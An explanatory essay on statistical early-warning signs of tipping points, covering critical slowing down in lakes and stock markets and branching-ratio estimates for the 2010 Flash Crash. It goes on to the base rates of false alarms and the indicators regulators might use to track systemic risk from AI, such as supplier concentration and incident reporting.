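At the tipping point, *r* reaches zero and nothing pulls the system back. An analyst who cannot observe *r* directly can look for rising variance and rising correlation. Rising correlation is the more specific sign, because variance also rises when shocks get stronger. If *σ* doubles and *r* stays the same, variance quadruples but correlation does not change.

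When a system recovers slowly, each reading also carries less information. When *r* is 0.1, each reading mostly repeats the last one, so 100 daily readings reveal about as much about the variance as 10 independent ones. When *r* is 1, they are equivalent to about 76. The estimates therefore become less reliable as the system nears its tipping point. The formulas also assume that *r* falls only slightly in the time the system takes to recover. If AI pushed a system past its tipping point within weeks, there might be too few readings to show a trend.

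The method has worked well in experiments. John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food supply of laboratory populations of water fleas, and saw signs of slowing up to 110 days, or about eight generations, before the tipping point. Lei Dai and colleagues found larger and slower fluctuations in yeast populations as they raised the death rate towards the point of collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added predatory bass to a lake on the border of Wisconsin and Michigan over three years until the food web changed. They left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison, and saw warning signs in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

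A later experiment tested whether anyone could act on the warning. Michael Pace, Carpenter and colleagues fertilised a lake until its indicators crossed limits set in advance, and then stopped. The algae soon died back, while another lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. This is probably the best evidence that a warning can come early enough to be useful, but the researchers had unusual advantages. They knew which regime shift to expect and what to measure, and they could remove the cause by no longer adding fertiliser.

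### No slowing before stock market crashes

The method did much worse in financial markets. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined three American share indices, one German and one British. For the Dow Jones index, they studied the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, using about four years of daily prices before each. They ended the data at the market's peak, at least a month before the crash, so that the crash itself could not create the signal.

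Before every crash, the variance rose strongly, but the correlation between one day's reading and the next rose little or not at all. In terms of the simple system, *σ* grew while *r* stayed about the same. Guttal and colleagues infer that crashes happen when shocks become more violent, even if the market is far from a tipping point. They mention another study that did report slowing in housing market data before 2008, so other markets may behave differently.

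Rising variance might still be a useful warning. In one study of 115 years of Dow prices, variance rose strongly 16 times. Nine of these rises came before crises, seven were false alarms, and no major crash occurred without one beforehand.

The count of nine successes is generous because it includes two warnings that began years early. One began more than three years before the 1929 crash, and the other began in December 1995, over four years before the dot-com crash. Anyone who sold their shares on the 1995 warning would have missed a doubling of the Dow, which has never since fallen back to its level of that month. If a warning has to begin within a year of the crisis, only seven of the 16 count as successes.

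### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test warning signs on famous collapses, and this can make a worthless sign look good. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never changed, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but chance sometimes pushed it below that size anyway.

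Researchers examined the data from just before each collapse in 266 runs that had collapsed by chance. Variance and the correlation between successive readings tended to rise, as they would before a real tipping point. This happens because a population that reaches the threshold by chance usually gets there through a quick string of losses, which makes successive readings look alike and spreads them over a wider range.

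The prosecutor's fallacy in the title is the mistake of thinking that, because few innocent people match a description, somebody who matches it is probably guilty. An investigator who read only the logs from before AI disasters could make a similar mistake. Warnings that appeared before nine disasters out of ten would be weak evidence of a coming disaster if they also appeared in eight ordinary weeks out of ten.

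The lake experiments largely avoid this bias because they include lakes that the researchers left alone. Guttal and colleagues reduced it by searching the whole 115 years for signals. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a mathematical model of an approaching tipping point to their data. The model gave no false signal in any of the 266 runs, though they do not claim it is immune to this bias.

Some collapses may give no warning. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), says that it may never be possible to detect transitions caused purely by chance in advance. Many common shocks may be just as undetectable. For example, computers running CrowdStrike's software worked normally until the faulty update arrived, and their recovery from disturbances did not slow in the weeks before it.

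### Measuring amplification directly

The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further events that each event directly sets off. A cascade can grow without limit once *n* reaches 1. Market records show when a price changed but not what triggered the change, so researchers estimate *n* by fitting a Hawkes process. In this model, events arrive at some background rate, and each event temporarily raises the chance of more. If *n* is constant and below 1, and the background rate is steady, *n* also equals the share of all events that earlier events triggered.

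*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) applies this model to the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash. It estimates *n* separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, using more than 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010.

| Period | Branching ratio | Total price changes per outside cause, 1/(1 − *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to mid-2000 | about 0.3 | 1.4 |
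| Late 2002 | about 0.6 | 2.5 |
| From 2007 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.3 to 5 |
| Peak of the Flash Crash | 0.95 | 20 |

Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise in the branching ratio to the growth of automated trading. They also compared the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 with 27 April, when a downgrade of Greece's debt caused a similar fall in prices. The ratio stayed normal on 27 April, as it should if news drove the fall. On 6 May it was already unusually high at 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes before the worst of the crash, so they suggested it might help to forecast such events.

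One crash is limited evidence for that claim. A reading counted as "unusually high" if it was higher than 95% of normal readings. With a new reading every five minutes, about four readings on an ordinary day would also be that high.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found no rise in the branching ratio, which stayed close to 1 throughout. Their model let the influence of each price change fade much more slowly, and they fitted it to two months of data at a time. In their results, the market became faster but not more prone to feedback.

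They also showed how the earlier result could have come about. They simulated a market in which *n* was always 1 but reactions sped up over the years, and analysed it with the short-window method. The method gave values below 1 that rose steadily, much like the original finding. In the early years, many reactions came after the 30-minute window had closed, so the method missed them.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the value of 1 was the false one. They generated events with no feedback, so *n* was 0, but let the background rate switch between levels. The standard fit gave an *n* close to 1.

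A shop shows how this can happen. Suppose 10 customers an hour arrive in quiet hours and 100 an hour in busy ones, there are equally many of each, and no customer influences any other. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) offers a simple estimate based on how many events occur in each period:

*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

The mean here is 55 customers an hour and the variance is about 2,080, mostly because busy hours differ so much from quiet ones. The formula gives 0.84, although the true value is 0. Someone who did not know about the busy hours would conclude that customers attract more customers.

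Both sides agree that fast feedback in the E-mini increased, but they disagree about whether the market moved closer to running out of control. If the law had set a limit of 0.9, a regulator would have found the market safely below it in 2009 by one method and above it since 1998 by the other. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reports in a short history that later studies that let the background rate vary over several months rejected the value of 1. That favours Filimonov and Sornette on the level, but their rising trend is still in doubt because of the simulation by Hardiman and colleagues.

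Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, shows that estimates of feedback also depend on what counts as an event. The official feed of US share prices combines quotes from more than a dozen exchanges, which arrive at slightly different times, so one price move often appears as two changes within a millisecond. In some heavily traded shares, these brief states account for about half of all recorded changes, and the model wrongly counts them as feedback. Fits to the raw feed found about three times as much feedback within one second as fits to a cleaned version. Even with the cleaned data, the total branching ratio depended on how finely the model let the background rate vary, and two standard statistical criteria favoured different versions. Lee recommends reporting only the feedback that occurs within a fixed time, such as one second. *Minimax and adaptive inference for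 branching ratios under long memory* (2026) supports this with a mathematical argument that short-term feedback can be estimated far better than the total from a limited record.

More data may not help near the threshold. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) suggests multiplying the number of events by (1 − *n*)² as a rule of thumb. With 10,000 events and an estimated *n* of 0.9, the result is 100, which is enough to measure the distance to the threshold to within roughly 10%. With a million events and an estimated *n* of 0.999, the result is only 1, and the true distance could easily be half or double the estimated distance.

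An average can also hide a short period of instability. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated systems whose branching ratio was 0.65, except for a brief episode at 1.35. A standard fit typically gave a constant ratio of 0.96. A regulator relying on that fit would have thought the system was always just below the critical value of 1, when it was usually well below it and had briefly been well above it.

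Sornette proposes a way to find such episodes. Applied to South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, the method indicated that spread within hospitals had collapsed by 28 May, two weeks before the usual indicator fell below 1. In real time, however, it would have been only a few days ahead of that indicator. Weak episodes are much harder to detect. By Sornette's formula, detecting a ratio of 1.1 takes about 12 times as many events as detecting a ratio of 1.35.

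Even a good estimate may not distinguish normal periods from stressed ones. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found that the estimate for a same-day electricity market was close to 1 in both, with an average difference of 0.0025, which makes it no use as a warning to the people who run the market.

Nagaraj and Lee also use a Hawkes process to describe groups of AI agents, though with made-up parameters. Regulators could have an advantage over people who study markets, because a company can make its agents record which message or file prompted each action. The company can then count the events that each action triggers instead of inferring them from timing. The count would be less complete where agents from different companies interact. It would also miss common shocks, such as a bad update that causes several agents to fail, because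 the agents did not trigger each other's failures.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose crises occur in 2% of years, and an indicator gives an alarm before 90% of them but also in 10% of quiet years. In 1,000 years there would be 20 crises and 980 quiet years. The indicator would give 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

Catching every crisis would raise the share of alarms that are right to just 17%. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of quiet years would raise it to 65%. A regulator could also use four such indicators and act only when at least three agree. If their errors were independent, 84% of the alarms would be right. In practice, a boom can set off several indicators at once, so the benefit would be smaller.

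An alarm that is right 16% of the time still has some value, because a crisis is then eight times as likely as usual. In a year without an alarm, the chance is only about 0.2%. If a crisis would cost £100 million and a precaution would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking after an alarm as long as it costs less than £16 million. An emergency exercise or a demand for more data could easily cost less than that, but shutting down a widely used service probably would not.

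Nobody knows the yearly chance that AI will cause a system-wide failure. Language models have been in wide use for about four years without one, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance were 20% a year, there would be a 41% chance of going four years without a failure. And if AI use keeps growing, the chance next year may be higher than in any of those four.

### What could regulators measure for AI?

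For now, measuring how institutions would cope is more practical than measuring the distance to a tipping point. Such measures also differ from the Capability Surge Index, which measures AI progress, and the AI Monoculture Index, which measures how similar AI traders are.

| Indicator | What it captures | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier concentration | How much would stop if one supplier failed | Suppliers and their customers | Sign up a second supplier but never test the switch |
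| Time to detect and contain a fault | How much damage is likely before someone stops it | The company itself | Start the clock at the first alert instead of when the fault began |
| Stress exercises | Whether staff and backups work under pressure | The participants and whoever runs the exercise | Ask for an easy scenario or rehearse for a known date |
| Incident reports | How often things go wrong, and which causes are shared | Developers and the companies that use their models | Label incidents as minor, or stop looking for them |

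Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Five equal suppliers give 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Dividing 1 by this number gives 5, the effective number of suppliers. Suppose three of the five build their products on the same underlying model. Counting by model then gives shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, a total of 0.44, and an effective number of about 2.3. Regulators would need separate counts for models, cloud providers and security software. The registers of technology contracts in EU finance are a start. Hospitals and water companies elsewhere may not know which model their software uses.

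The effective number can still be too high, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Investment returns offer a rough check. Meng and Chen found that in periods of stress, returns spread 41% further apart among fund managers they classed as not using AI. Among those they classed as using it, the spread widened by only 8%, which could easily be chance. We would expect this if AI users share the same errors in calm and stressed periods alike. However, the study period included few crises, and Meng and Chen had to infer which managers used AI.

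Detection and containment times are the closest of the four to a direct measure of the margin for error. If a fault's damage doubles every ten minutes, it reaches eight times the initial damage when containment takes half an hour, and 64 times when it takes an hour. Average times can be very misleading because they leave out faults that nobody has found yet. If a company found nine faults within an hour each, but a tenth has gone unnoticed for days, its average detection time is still an hour or less.

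Planting harmless faults at random times would solve much of this, because the inspector knows when each one began. It could also provide a practical test for critical slowing down. Suppose a hospital needs 20 minutes to recover from a planted five-minute outage of its AI software, and a year later it needs an hour to recover from the same outage. Its staff are probably losing the ability to work without the software, even if the software has become more reliable. Ordinary outages would be harder to interpret, since a slower recovery might only mean that the outage was worse.

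Stress exercises can partly make up for the shortage of past failures. Mehta would test the proposed AI safety scores in exercises where one team attacks and another defends, and the same approach could test the other indicators. If 40 banks took part in an exercise, and those with low supplier concentration and fast detection recovered no sooner than the rest, those two indicators would deserve little weight. If they did recover sooner, the result would be less conclusive, because the exercise covers only failures its designers thought of. Surprise exercises are harder to game, but they disrupt real work, so a regulator could not run one in a busy emergency department.

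Incident reports are the easiest indicator to misread. Suppose the true number of incidents rises from 200 to 300 a year, but the share that companies report falls from 50% to 20%. Reports drop from 100 to 60, and the system appears to be getting safer. A rule that punishes companies for high counts would encourage them to underreport.

A method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen could also estimate how many AI incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 60 incidents, outside researchers independently find 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the developers' 60, or a fifth. If their 40 are also a fifth of all incidents, the total is about 200. This is probably an underestimate, because both groups tend to notice the most conspicuous incidents. But it would distinguish a fall in reporting from a fall in incidents, which a simple count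 cannot do.

Mehta proposes a standard form that would record where a model is in use, the evidence of what it did and who had access to it. Officials would revise the form at least once a year, and sooner if a new kind of danger appeared. Revisions would keep the form relevant, but changing the categories would make counts hard to compare from year to year. Statistical agencies deal with this by keeping a few core questions fixed for decades and changing the rest.
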